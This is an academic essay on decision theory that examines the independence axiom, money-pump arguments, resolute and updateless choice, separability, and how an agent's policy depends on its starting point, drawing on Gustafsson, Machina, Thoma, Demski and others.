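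Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure, because removing the plans the agent would abandon can also remove the plan it likes best. Chew and Epstein model it as a game between one person's selves at different times, in which each self chooses the best option available given what the later selves will do. The resulting behaviour is consistent over time even though the preferences are not.

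The agent that loses in the money pump knows that it would accept the swap, so it removes the free policy, "decline, then keep the ticket", from its list before comparing values. Paying the $1,000 is the better of the two policies that remain. The dominance proof doesn't apply to an agent that maximises over a shortened list.

We can also see the fee as the price of a commitment device. Etchart-Vincent distinguishes between outside help in carrying out a sophisticated plan, such as throwing away one's bottles after deciding not to drink, and outside help in carrying out the plan one really prefers. The trader sells the second kind by ensuring, for $1,000, that nobody will tempt the agent to give up its ticket. A resolute agent sticks to its plan without this help, so it has no reason to pay him. Whether it is rational to stick to a plan in this way is a separate question.

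### When free information hurts

Information that costs nothing cannot hurt a policy chooser, so long as nobody reacts to its being informed. Suppose the agent has to choose an act without the information, and let L(a) be the lottery that act a leads to. If it will be informed first, it can choose any policy that assigns an act to each possible observation. One such policy is "do a whatever I observe", which also leads to L(a). Everything it could have had without the information is still on its list, so its best option is at least as good as before:

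max over policies π of V(L(π)) ≥ max over acts a of V(L(a)).

This holds for any valuation, but it fails if other people change what they do, for example if an insurer charges more to anyone who has seen the result of a medical test. Then "do a whatever I observe" no longer leads to L(a).

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves that an agent that violates independence but conditions on new information will sometimes refuse free information. To see why, suppose an agent with the $1M and $3M preferences has to pick one of two bets. The first pays $3M if a die lands on 1 to 4 and a coin lands heads. The second pays $1M if the die lands on 1 to 4. Without further information, the agent picks the first bet, a 1/3 chance of $3M, which it values at 0.6.

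Suppose someone offers to tell the agent how the die landed before it picks. If the die landed on 5 or 6, the choice makes no difference. If it landed on 1 to 4, the agent will choose $1M for sure over a 1/2 chance of $3M. Accepting the information therefore gives it a 2/3 chance of $1M, which is worth only 0.5, so it would rather not know. If its utility rises linearly up to $1M and at half that rate above $1M, it would pay up to about $118,000 to avoid being told.

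A policy chooser with the same valuation isn't harmed by learning how the die landed, because it still takes the 1/2 chance of $3M after a roll of 1 to 4, as it planned.

Wakker concludes that anyone who never refuses free information must satisfy independence, and he offers this as an argument for the axiom. He states that the agent in his proof cannot settle in advance what it will choose after receiving the information. The argument is strong against such agents, but the policy chooser can settle its choice in advance. Wakker grants that readers may see his paper more as a proposal about how to set up decision problems than as a defence of independence.

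Even for an agent that conditions, perfect information never has negative value if the agent satisfies a weak dominance axiom, as Schlee shows in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*. If the agent in the example learned how both the die and the coin landed, it would pick the $3M bet on heads and the $1M bet on tails, which gives it a 1/3 chance of each prize. In the rank-dependent valuation, $3M keeps its weight of 0.3 and $1M gets a weight of 0.2, so the lottery is worth 0.8, compared with 0.6 with no information. Information can make the agent worse off when it removes only some of the risk and leaves a gamble to choose or refuse.

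The mother does not have this protection, because she violates dominance. The coin's result is the only thing to learn in her problem, and if she conditions on it, she abandons her favourite plan. She would therefore prefer to decide without seeing the result.

### Two rules for updating sets of probabilities

So far, the agent has known the probabilities. Two worked-out systems cover agents that don't know them, and in both, unrealised branches affect the update. Both systems replace the single prior with a set of priors and rank each plan by its lowest expected utility over the set. This ranking satisfies dominance, because if a plan's payoff rises in every state, its expected utility rises under every prior, and so its lowest expected utility rises too.

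*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of Ellsberg's urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent's priors all put the chance of black at 1/3, but they range from 1/4 to 5/12 for red. A bet pays 1 if it wins. Betting on black guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, and betting on red guarantees only 1/4. But if yellow also pays 1, the bet on red guarantees 2/3 and the bet on black only 7/12. So the agent plans to bet on black when yellow pays nothing, and on red when yellow pays 1.

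Before it bets, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions every prior on this, the chance of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black then guarantees at least a 4/9 chance of winning, compared with 3/7 for red, so the agent bets on black in both problems and abandons its plan for the second one.

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent conditions only some of the priors, and the plan determines which ones. When yellow pays nothing, the chance of black ranges from 1/2 to 4/7 in the largest set the rules allow, and the agent still bets on black. When yellow pays 1, the chance of black ranges from 4/9 to 1/2 in that set. The minimum expected payoff is then 1/2 for red and 4/9 for black, so the agent bets on red as planned.

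The rules guarantee that the chosen plan remains at least as good as any available plan that differs from it only after the observed event. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that such rules exist for every ranking of this kind and every event that has positive probability under all the priors. They also prove that no rule that keeps both the utility function and the worst-case form of the ranking can preserve the order of all the available plans, including those the agent didn't choose. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2009) extends the approach to other kinds of ambiguity aversion and to preferences based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom 2011) provides algorithms for it.

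Machina's formula would preserve the whole order. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, note that an agent can always be dynamically consistent if it gives up separability. The drawback is that if the agent started with a worst-case ranking over a set of priors, its later preferences will typically not have that form.

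Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 for AI agents whose environment is too complex for them to model exactly, accepts this price and enlarges the form. Let W(f, g) be the lowest expected payoff over the set when the agent gets f if the observed event happens and g if it doesn't. After the event, the value of f is

[W(f, g) − W(0, g)] / [W(1, g) − W(0, g)],

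where 0 and 1 stand for the lowest and highest possible payoffs. Only the term W(f, g) depends on f, so the agent ranks its options exactly as Machina's formula would. The other terms rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. To keep the updated ranking within the theory, each member of the set may carry a scale factor and a constant. The constant records the payoff that the agent expected on the branches that did not happen.

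In the urn example, the formula gives black 4/7 and red 3/7 when yellow pays nothing, and black 4/9 and red 5/9 when yellow pays 1. The agent follows its plan in both problems. The guarantee is stronger than Hanany and Klibanoff's because it covers the ranking of all remaining options, as long as the denominator is positive. But the formula contains g, so the agent has to know what it would have received in the worlds it has ruled out.

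## Whether it is rational to keep to the policy after an observation

An agent that violates the independence axiom can escape the money pump by refusing an offer it would accept if the choice stood alone. Whether the refusal is rational depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that an agent need only consider the outcomes it can still reach. If the principle is true, the agent can avoid a certain loss only by choosing irrationally later. If it is false, the main argument for the axiom has a false premise.

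In the independence pump, the trader offers $1M for the ticket after the die has landed on 1 to 4, when the ticket has a 1/2 chance of paying $3M. A resolute agent keeps the ticket anyway.

### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all. He tests most of them on a money pump against cyclic preferences, but his objections also apply to the ticket.

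On the counter-preferential approach, the agent still prefers the $1M when the trader offers it, but follows its plan. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the description of an outcome already includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent prefers the $1M all things considered, no further concern could justify keeping the ticket. The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that the agent has a reason to keep to such a plan because it does better by following it than if it had never adopted it. The plan gives it a 1/2 chance of $3M, which is better than the 1/3 chance, less $1,000, that it would have had if it had paid the trader. Gustafsson answers that this comparison mattered when the agent was choosing a plan, but the alternative to keeping the ticket is now $1M.

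On the revision approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it prefers the ticket when the trader makes his offer. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its preferences to avoid exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He also thinks this approach changes the decision problem. The tree should show turning the trader down and turning him down while altering one's preferences as separate options. We can then attach a penalty to altering one's preferences. If the penalty is high enough, the agent keeps its preferences and faces the original pump.

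On the constraint approach, an agent that adopts a plan can no longer depart from it. This is a strange view of planning, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. Gustafsson draws a comparison with Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either free or tied to the mast. Tying himself up was an extra option, and so is any plan that removes later choices. Such an option could also have drawbacks that make it not worth taking.

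The second-order approach leaves the agent's ordinary preferences unchanged and adds a higher-level preference for steadfastness, which motivates the agent to keep to the plan. But the axioms apply to an agent's overall preferences. Gustafsson says that if the agent cares about being steadfast, that concern belongs in those preferences, and a second level is unnecessary.

This leads to the fine-grained approach, in which outcomes record whether the agent kept to its plan. The agent can then prefer "the ticket, having kept to the plan" to "$1M, having abandoned it", even though it prefers $1M to the ticket. Gustafsson objects that this preference is irrational, because having decided to do something is not a reason to do it, and the agent's original reasons for the plan no longer apply.

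An agent might instead care about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks this gives weight to a sunk cost, because by the time the agent pays for something, it has already lost the chance to keep it for free. A defender could reply that the agent needs this preference only at the start, when it is deciding whether to pay the $1,000 and nothing is sunk yet. But once the agent has turned the trader down, the trader can no longer pump it, so the preference has no effect and the agent accepts the swap. Gustafsson says that since the agent can foresee this, it should treat the free ticket as already lost. He grants that this places substantive limits on what a rational agent may care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

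The conservative approach is weaker, requiring an agent to follow the plan unless they prefer to abandon it. It doesn't require the agent with the ticket to keep to the plan, because they prefer the $1M, but it matters for the completeness axiom. Take the person with no preference between an orange and either of two apples, one slightly worse than the other. They pass up the better apple, planning to keep the orange, and then someone offers them the worse apple. The conservative approach requires them to keep the orange. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in switching, because the person's only reason to avoid the worse apple was that the better one was available, which it no longer is.

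*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum essay, develops a similar idea into a formal rule for agents that cannot compare all their options. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that it earlier ranked strictly below another of them. The essay includes a proof that agents using this rule with backward induction never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. They let the past affect their choices without acting against any present preference. The ticket holder needs a stronger defence, because it has a preference that seems to favour the swap.

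### Thornley's dilemma and the updateless reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley summarised Gustafsson's argument as a dilemma in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*. The resolute agent either acts against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences, which is no defence of the ones it started with.

The essay's author replied that an agent that cares about its whole trajectory neither overrides its preferences nor changes them, because it wants the same thing at every node. It seems to act against its preferences only if we assume that its real preferences are the ones it would have after conditioning on its observations.

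The reply comes from a defense of ergodicity economics, but it is clearer for an agent that ranks policies. The rank-dependent agent valued the policy of keeping the ticket at 0.6 and the policy of swapping it at 0.5. If it is updateless, then after the die lands on 1 to 4 it still compares these two policies and counts the worlds in which the die landed on 5 or 6. The values are therefore unchanged, and it keeps the ticket.

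This reply answers the dilemma, since the agent has stable preferences and acts on them, but it denies separability. The agent would take $1M over a 1/2 chance of $3M in a plain choice, and Thornley's first option treats that as the agent's preference at the swap. That is justified only if the swap is equivalent to a plain choice, as separability implies. So neither the dilemma nor the reply can persuade someone who doesn't already share its assumption about separability.

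*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a short critical essay on Gustafsson's book, similarly complains that his case against resolute choice relies on the principle that resolute agents reject. This is a fair description of his objection to the counter-preferential approach, but a less fair one of his discussion of the fine-grained approach, where he argues that past plans and sunk costs give an agent no reason to act. However, that argument targets agents that care about having made a plan or about being exploited, and an updateless agent need not care about either. It keeps the ticket because of what it would have received on 5 or 6. Gustafsson could reply that those worlds are as irrelevant as a sunk cost, but that is the claim in dispute.

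A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* defended separability more directly, arguing that anyone who violates it forgoes money, because they could satisfy their preferences better in their current circumstances. The commenter concluded that it would be odd to worry about money pumps and yet give up separability. But the two losses differ. The agent that pays the trader $1,000 is worse off however the die and the coin land, whereas the agent that keeps its ticket gives up $1M if the coin lands tails and gains $2M if it lands heads.

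The case for separability is clearer if we imagine two people with the same valuation. One has held a ticket since before the die was rolled, and the other was just given an identical ticket, when nothing else could have happened. Each now has a 1/2 chance of $3M and an offer of $1M. The first person, who is updateless, refuses the offer and the second accepts it, although their prospects are the same from here on. To defend this difference, we need a reason why it should matter to the first person that the die could have landed on 5 or 6.

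### Risks that did not materialise

Machina's reason is that a risk someone has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted in Johanna Thoma, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, 2018). A diner may choose a lighter main course because of the starter they have already eaten. Similarly, when deciding how much more risk to accept, the ticket holder may take into account the 1/3 risk of ending up with nothing that they have already borne.

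His example of the mother with one treat makes the idea more attractive. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, she has no favourite between Abigail and Benjamin, and she tosses a coin that lands heads, which assigns the treat to Abigail. She now prefers to give it to Abigail, although neither child has become more deserving and the only relevant change is that Benjamin has had his chance.

If outcomes record only who gets the treat, separability implies that this mother is back where she started once the coin has landed. If she still has the coin, she should prefer to toss it again. The same is true after every toss, so she would never hand over the treat. Either she is wrong to want a toss at all, or the first toss should affect what she does afterwards.

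Gustafsson chooses neither and gives the standard reply that, if the mother's preference for the toss is rational, getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. After the coin lands heads, she can reach a fair outcome by giving the treat to Abigail or an unfair one by giving it to Benjamin. Her choice depends only on the outcomes she can still reach, so the example is not a counterexample to separability.

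Both sides therefore agree about what the mother should do, but disagree about whether the reason lies in the outcomes or in the branch that did not occur. Gustafsson allows the mother to care about the past, namely how a child came to get a treat, but forbids the resolute agent to care about how it came to be choosing between $1M and a ticket. He needs to explain why the first concern is rational and the second is irrational.

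Machina's defence is stronger for the mother than for someone with Allais's preferences about money, possibly because fairness involves other people. Benjamin exists however the coin lands, and he could reasonably complain if his mother ignored the result. Nobody has such a complaint about the ticket, because a roll of 5 or 6 would have affected only the agent, and the agent did not in fact suffer the loss it risked.

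### Valuing chances for their own sake

Bradley and Stefánsson explain preferences like the mother's by supposing that people value chances as well as outcomes. They use "chance" to mean an objective probability rather than someone's degree of belief. They suggest that the chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, so a half chance of a treat is worth more than half as much as the treat.

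Suppose that a chance p of the treat is worth √p to a child. Giving the treat to one child has a total value of 1. A fair coin toss gives each child a half chance, worth about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The mother can therefore prefer the toss without favouring either child.

They explain Ellsberg's puzzle in the same way. If you bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, your chance of winning could be anything from zero to one. If a fair coin picks the colour you bet on, your chance is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Someone who values each increase in the chance of winning less than the last will prefer a sure one-half chance to an even gamble between no chance and a certain win.

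The usual argument that such people are irrational assumes both separability and Reduction. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people can value chances in ways that justify violating both principles in the right circumstances. They also say that these people need not be dynamically inconsistent, even if they use sophisticated choice, which they note most decision theorists think rationality requires. If they are right, the mother can give Abigail the treat after the coin lands without overriding her own preferences, because she values Benjamin's having had an equal chance.

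An agent with these attitudes will sometimes avoid information and will care about when it learns the result of a gamble. Bradley and Stefánsson deny that this makes the attitudes irrational. Someone who tosses a coin to give each child a real chance has an obvious reason to care whether the coin has landed.

They leave open whether we should describe the chances as part of the outcomes or give up the rule that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. The choice matters to the dispute about independence because the mother may satisfy the axiom if outcomes include chances, but her preference for the toss violates it if they don't.

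Thoma objects to giving chances a value of their own. She argues that if we do, instrumental rationality alone can no longer require an agent to value a larger chance of a good thing more than a smaller one. We would then have no grounds for criticising an agent that liked small chances.

### Which preferences define an agent's ends

Instrumental rationality is taking good means to one's ends. Thoma argues that the dispute over separability looks unresolvable because people disagree, often without saying so, about which of an agent's attitudes define its ends.

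Her example is Frieda, who has the Allais preferences. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing. If the ticket is higher than 89, Frieda can take $1M for certain or a gamble that pays $5M unless the ticket is number 100. Before the draw, she would rather plan to take the gamble, but when she learns that the ticket is higher than 89, she prefers the certain $1M.

The two standards from Thoma's objection to the money pump also conflict here. Frieda should take the $1M if she goes by her preferences among the prospects still open, but gamble if she goes by her preferences among those open at the start. She still has her original preferences, so gambling would not mean obeying a past self. Neither standard makes her preferences irrational. If both standards matter, she should look for a compromise between them, but even then she doesn't have to satisfy separability.

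Thoma then raises a problem for both standards. If preferences among uncertain prospects can be ends in themselves, even dominance is hard to defend. Someone might want security so much that they choose a guaranteed result over a gamble that is better in every state. Or suppose you toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and you could add free extra candy if the friend on your left wins. You might refuse because this would make the toss less equal. If you value equal prospects as an end, your refusal is not instrumentally irrational.

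To justify dominance, Thoma considers a third standard, on which only attitudes to outcomes define an agent's ends and gambles are just means to good outcomes. But within limits, this standard leaves open how much risk an agent should take. In her example, the Cookie Monster wants only cookies and can either keep 40 or toss a fair coin for a chance at 100. Both choices seem reasonable ways to pursue cookies, though giving up 99 cookies for the same toss would be unreasonable.

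Suppose Frieda, like the agent in the money pump, pays a small fee before the draw so that she can't change her mind. This fails the third standard, because gambling without paying would have been better in every state. But she can avoid the loss by keeping her money and then gambling, even though she would by then prefer not to. That preference is about how much risk to take and is not one of her ends, so acting against it is no more irrational than the Cookie Monster's choosing the toss on a day when it feels like playing safe.

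This directly challenges the first option in Thornley's dilemma. Acting against a preference is irrational if the preference defines what the agent is trying to achieve, but not if the preference is only one of several acceptable ways to pursue that aim. Gustafsson would object that if a preference already includes everything the agent cares about, the agent has no such choice. Thoma would reply that an agent can care only about cookies and still have more than one reasonable way to pursue them.

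Her argument has limits as a defence of updateless agents. It permits Frieda to keep to her policy but doesn't require it, because she could also decline to pay the fee and then take the $1M. It also doesn't cover temptation, where someone's preferences among outcomes change, as with Hammond's potential addict. Someone who stops taking the drug as planned, while preferring to continue, acts against the ends they have at that moment. Nor does the argument help the mother if she values the toss as more than a means to good outcomes. She must then either describe fairness as part of the outcome, as Gustafsson does, or treat prospects as ends and accept that dominance no longer binds her.

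### Whether Omega refutes separability

Counterfactual mugging may give a reason to reject separability that has nothing to do with risk or fairness. When Omega asks for $100 after tails, the only outcomes still possible are losing $100 and keeping it, so separability implies that you should refuse. If paying is rational, separability is false, even for someone who maximises expected dollars.

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the principle on similar grounds, arguing that an agent can succeed in some decision problems only by choosing on behalf of its counterparts in other branches as well as for itself. This won't persuade people who think you should keep the $100, since they deny that paying is a success.

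In a variant of the story that relies less on intuition, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who conditions on the result refuses in both cases, because paying can't affect what they receive in the world they are in, and so they always get nothing. Someone who pays in both cases always ends up with $9,900. The policy of refusing is therefore worse in every state than the policy of paying.

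Gustafsson could reply that passing up a certain gain is less serious than being exploited. He discusses a trader who offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades, but takes it all back and charges a fee if you never stop. Whenever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, so even an agent with perfectly good preferences forgoes a certain gain. He concludes that only exploitation is a sign of irrationality. This reply is weaker in Omega's game, which has a best policy that the agent could have followed.

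Someone who accepts that paying is rational can still defend the narrower principle that an unrealised branch matters at a choice point only if what the agent does there affects that branch. On tails, your choice affects the heads branch through Omega's prediction. The ticket holder's choice doesn't affect the unrealised branch, because the ticket pays nothing if the die lands on 5 or 6, whatever the holder would have done about the swap. Under this principle, you should therefore pay Omega, and the ticket holder should take the $1M. The principle is also strong enough for the two-stage derivation of independence, because the prize C in that tree doesn't depend on the choice between A and B.

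Omega's game therefore counts against separability as Gustafsson states it, but not against the part of it that supports the independence axiom. However, someone who would pay Omega cannot defend the axiom by dismissing a branch just because it is over. They have to say that the branch is irrelevant because their choice doesn't affect it. The mother will answer that her choice after tails can make the whole arrangement fair or unfair without changing anything that happens on heads.

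### Choosing in advance to become updateless

Garrabrant defends updateless agents by arguing that other agents would want to become like them. Frieda, for example, would pay to bind herself to the gamble. It seems odd to call a choice irrational when a rational agent would take steps to ensure it.

The standard reply is that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it produces are irrational. Suppose a rich eccentric gives $1M to anyone who takes a pill that makes them burn a $10 note every morning. It makes sense to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that it makes sense to burn the notes. If the pill wore off after the money arrived, nobody would have a reason to keep burning them.

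The self-modification argument assumes something like the principle that any plan it is rational to choose must also be rational to carry out. Schwarz finds that some forms of causal decision theory violate this principle even for ideally rational agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant between their choices. This could be a fault in those theories or evidence against the principle. Either way, we can't take the principle for granted in the harder cases where the agent observes something between choosing the plan and carrying it out.

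The comparison with the pill fits Omega's game fairly well. Omega rewards you on heads for being disposed to pay on tails, and the payment itself gains you nothing. Since Omega predicts reliably, you cannot get the reward without the disposition, but a critic can still say that the payment is a loss that comes with having a useful disposition.

It fits the mother less well. The eccentric's $1M is yours whether or not you go on burning notes, but the mother's plan is valuable only if she carries it out. If she was always going to give Ben the treat however the coin landed, Abbie never had a chance. Likewise, the ticket holder wanted a 1/3 chance of $3M and has that chance only if it will refuse the swap. In both cases, the later acts are part of what the agent valued at the start.

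Someone designing an agent can set much of this aside, because they can choose which disposition to build by comparing the policies that different dispositions would carry out. Suppose the designer ranks lotteries by a valuation that violates independence, and nobody rewards or punishes the disposition itself. Then no agent will do better by that ranking than one that picks the best policy and keeps to it, and an expected utility maximiser would sometimes do worse. But for an agent that has never modified itself and is already looking at the trader's $1M, this shows only that being an agent that refuses would have been better, judged from before the roll.

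## How far back the policy must reach

Without independence, the best thing to do now can depend on outcomes that stopped being possible long ago. An agent that keeps to its policy must therefore know when the policy started and have some record of what it might have faced since then. An example with a single coin toss specifies both, but in ordinary life the agent isn't given this information.

### Two couples with the same choice

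Garrabrant's couple ranks plans by the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, which were 9 and 3 for Atlanta, 5 and 8 for Boston, and 5 and 10 for California. Let p be the chance of California before Bob heard about the job. The plan "otherwise Atlanta" scores (9 − 4p)(3 + 7p) and "otherwise Boston" scores 5(8 + 2p). The first score minus the second is

(1 − p)(28p − 13).

If we ignore plans that randomise between the two cities, Atlanta is the better fallback when p was above 13/28 (about 46%), and Boston is when p was below it.

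Suppose two couples with these utilities have both just learned that Bob did not get the job. The first couple had an 80% chance of California and the second had a 20% chance. The first moves to Atlanta and the second to Boston, although they have the same options and the same tastes. They choose differently only because their earlier odds differed, so a couple that had forgotten its odds could not work out where to live.

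The starting point also matters. Suppose that a year ago there was a 50% chance that Alice's employer would transfer the couple to Atlanta without giving them a say. The transfer fell through, and Bob then had his 80% chance of California. From last year's standpoint, the couple had a 50% chance of the transfer, a 40% chance of California and a 10% chance of having to choose.

| Policy starts | Score if they choose Atlanta | Score if they choose Boston |
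|---|---|---|
| Today | 27 | 40 |
| Last month, before Bob heard about the job | 49.88 | 48 |
| Last year, before the employer decided | 42.92 | 44.1 |

The best city changes each time we move the start back. If we start from last month, when the odds favoured Bob, Alice gets her way. Last year's odds also included a large chance of what Alice wanted most, so starting from then gives Bob his way. Dynamic consistency requires the couple to keep to the policy they judged best at the start, but it doesn't specify when the start was.

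The record does not have to be a full history. Let a and b be the amounts that the closed branches add to Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, and let r be the probability, at the start, of reaching the present choice. Atlanta is then better exactly when

4b > 5a + 13r.

From last month, a is 4, b is 8 and r is 0.2, so the left side is larger, at 32 against 22.6. From last year, a is 6.5, b is 5.5 and r is 0.1, so the left side is smaller, at 22 against 33.8. The comparison needs only these three numbers, but to calculate a and b the couple must know what they would have done on every branch that closed.

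Wakker considers this a drawback of resolute choice because the current decision depends on everything that might have happened. He reports Machina's answer that an agent may ignore events from long ago if their effect on the distant future has faded. Under the couple's rule, their effect does not fade. As more branches close, r shrinks while a and b grow, so the decision comes to depend almost entirely on the past.

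### Which earlier moment, and which prior

Garrabrant advises people who are surprised by something to follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought of the possibility earlier. For this couple, "earlier" could mean last month or last year, and what they should do depends on which it is.

One way to set the starting point is to ask what the agent had in mind. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formalisation removes its conflict with preferences that violate expected utility. In the earlier version, Hill held that only the contingencies the decision maker plans for count. On that view, the relevant tree is the one the couple considered when they made their plan. This gives them a starting point, but it makes the right city depend on when they happened to plan, and a couple that never planned has no starting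 point.

We also have to choose which probabilities to use. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that people value objective chances, which would settle whose probabilities to use but not which date to take them from. The chance of California was 40% last year and 80% last month, and both figures were correct at the time.

An agent may also have failed to think of a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that when such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it should revise its prior and use the revised prior to judge its plan again. This differs from conditioning because the agent adds possibilities instead of ruling them out. In the forum discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, the proposal's defenders explain that the agent does what would have been best under the prior it now thinks it should have started with.

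Suppose the couple plans from last year's standpoint, but Alice learns only today that her employer nearly transferred them. Without that knowledge, they would have treated last year like last month and chosen Atlanta. Under the proposal, they now put the 50% chance into the prior they should have had and choose Boston, even though the transfer can no longer happen.

A couple that maximised the sum of their utilities would avoid these difficulties. Closed branches add the same amount to both options, so moving the start back shrinks Boston's lead from 1 to r but never reverses it. For an updateless agent that maximises expected utility, closed branches matter only if something in the world responds to its policy, as Omega does. Such an agent needs a starting point much less often, but it still needs one, because a policy that starts after the coin has landed tails gives it no reason to pay.

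### A weaker form of separability

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, try to limit how much the past can matter. They find Machina's case against full separability compelling, but think a risk that did not materialise should affect an agent only if it changed the agent's opportunities. Their principle, weak consequentialism, applies when an agent reaches a choice where every lottery on offer was already available at the start. If one of those lotteries was a best option at the start, choosing it now must still be acceptable.

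They assume that the agent is dynamically consistent, has continuous preferences and always prefers better odds of better prizes. For such an agent, they prove that weak consequentialism is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. If we plot the lotteries over three prizes in a triangle, independence implies that the lines joining equally good lotteries are straight and parallel, while betweenness implies only that they are straight.

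The mother with one treat shows why the principle rules out a strict preference for mixtures. Suppose she can give the treat to Abbie outright or toss a coin. On heads Ben gets it, and on tails she can give it to Abbie or toss again. Her best plan is to toss once and give it to Abbie on tails. But after tails she can choose a fair toss, which was her favourite lottery at the start, so weak consequentialism allows her to toss again. If she planned to do that, Abbie's chance would fall to 25%, which the mother ranks below an even chance.

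Gul and Lantto set this example aside in a footnote, saying that fairness in allocating indivisible prizes is perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational behaviour under uncertainty. Garrabrant's couple also fails the test, because it prefers a lottery with a 17.5% chance of Atlanta and an 82.5% chance of Boston to either city for certain. The compromise therefore excludes the agents with the most understandable reason to violate independence.

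It does admit some agents with the preferences used in the money pump. Take one that counts every chance of getting nothing twice. It values a lottery at

V = Σ w(x)p(x)u(x) / Σ w(x)p(x),

where w is 2 for getting nothing and 1 for any other prize. Let $0, $1M and $3M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.8. A sure $1M is then worth 1 and a 1/2 chance of $3M is worth 0.93, but a 1/3 chance of $3M is worth 0.56 and a 2/3 chance of $1M only 0.5. The agent violates independence and satisfies betweenness.

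Gul and Lantto also prove that an agent of this kind acts, within each decision tree, as if it maximised expected utility, although its utility function can differ between trees. It can therefore settle each later choice separately. In their example, if "drive if it rains, cycle if it is sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is sunny" are both among your best plans for getting to work, then "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" must be equally good.

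The agent that counts nothing twice needs to record only one number, the value v of its best policy at the start. At any later point, it can score each prize x at w(x)(u(x) − v) and pick the option with the highest expected score. But v depends on which point counts as the start. If the agent has held the ticket since before the die roll, v is 0.56. After a roll of 1 to 4, the 1/2 chance of $3M scores 0.56 and the sure $1M scores 0.44, so it keeps the ticket. If someone gives it the ticket after the roll, v is 1. The gamble then scores −0.1 and the $1M scores 0, so it swaps.

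### Learning without updating

An early starting point brings a different danger. The agent may never learn what problem it faces, even if it maximises expected utility. Abram Demski points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that theorists who say an updateless agent pays Omega assume that its prior matches the story. A realistic agent would start with a broad prior and have to discover that the story applies.

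Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards handsomely reward anyone whose policy matches a conditioning agent's. If their reward is worth more than Omega's offer, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega even when it can see that it is on Earth. Further evidence makes no difference, because the agent keeps weighting Lizard World at 50%.

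A commenter objected that conditioning agents have a similar problem, since an agent that expected a god to reward it after death for never eating apples might avoid them all its life. Demski replied that evidence can at least lower the probability a conditioning agent gives to such a god, whereas an updateless agent uses only its prior probability.

An agent that violates independence is even more exposed, because odd worlds can sway it even if they contain no lizards who read policies. If the couple's prior includes such worlds, in which Bob does extremely well whatever they decide, b rises, which favours Atlanta.

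Demski suggests a rule called eventual learning. At each time, the agent follows the policy that is best under a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time advances without limit. In one of his cases, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A standard updateless agent pays forever. Under eventual learning, the agent at some point treats the toss as settled and stops paying. Demski does not fully endorse the rule, and uses it mainly to show that refusing to update can prevent learning.

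The rule replaces a fixed starting point with a moving one, so the agent's preferences can change as time passes. A couple whose starting point trailed six months behind the present would move to Atlanta after Bob lost the job. Half a year later the job would no longer count, and they would pay a penny to switch to Boston. Demski's imagined opponent objects more generally that an agent that updates has a reason to modify itself to stop updating. Demski answers that he knows of no proof that updateless agents avoid modifying themselves, and that an agent able to see how poor its prior is might well want to change.

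He also sketches a way to limit the payments without updating. Suppose Omega will come five times and you have $500. You choose how often to pay by maximising the product of your final wealth if the coin landed heads and if it landed tails. Paying twice is best, giving $20,500 × $300, or 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero. Like the couple's rule, this one violates independence, and here the violation keeps you from giving up everything for a world that did not happen.

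The 2025 essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* challenges the starting point. Its author spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found no agreement on how far back an agent should go. On the strongest view, the agent should honour every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it existed, in case someone studied its code when deciding whether to build it. It would then act on the beliefs of an agent that knew only what pure reason can establish. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it could follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation.

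The essay's alternative is for an agent to choose a policy using everything it knows now and commit to it from now on. Such an agent would pay Omega if it had foreseen the game before the toss. A couple that first commits today chooses Boston, but would go to Atlanta if it had committed last month. Because the policy starts on the date of a real commitment, there is no need to guess what one would have planned. The author concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself from birth would commit while it still knew almost nothing, and so would have many of the same problems.

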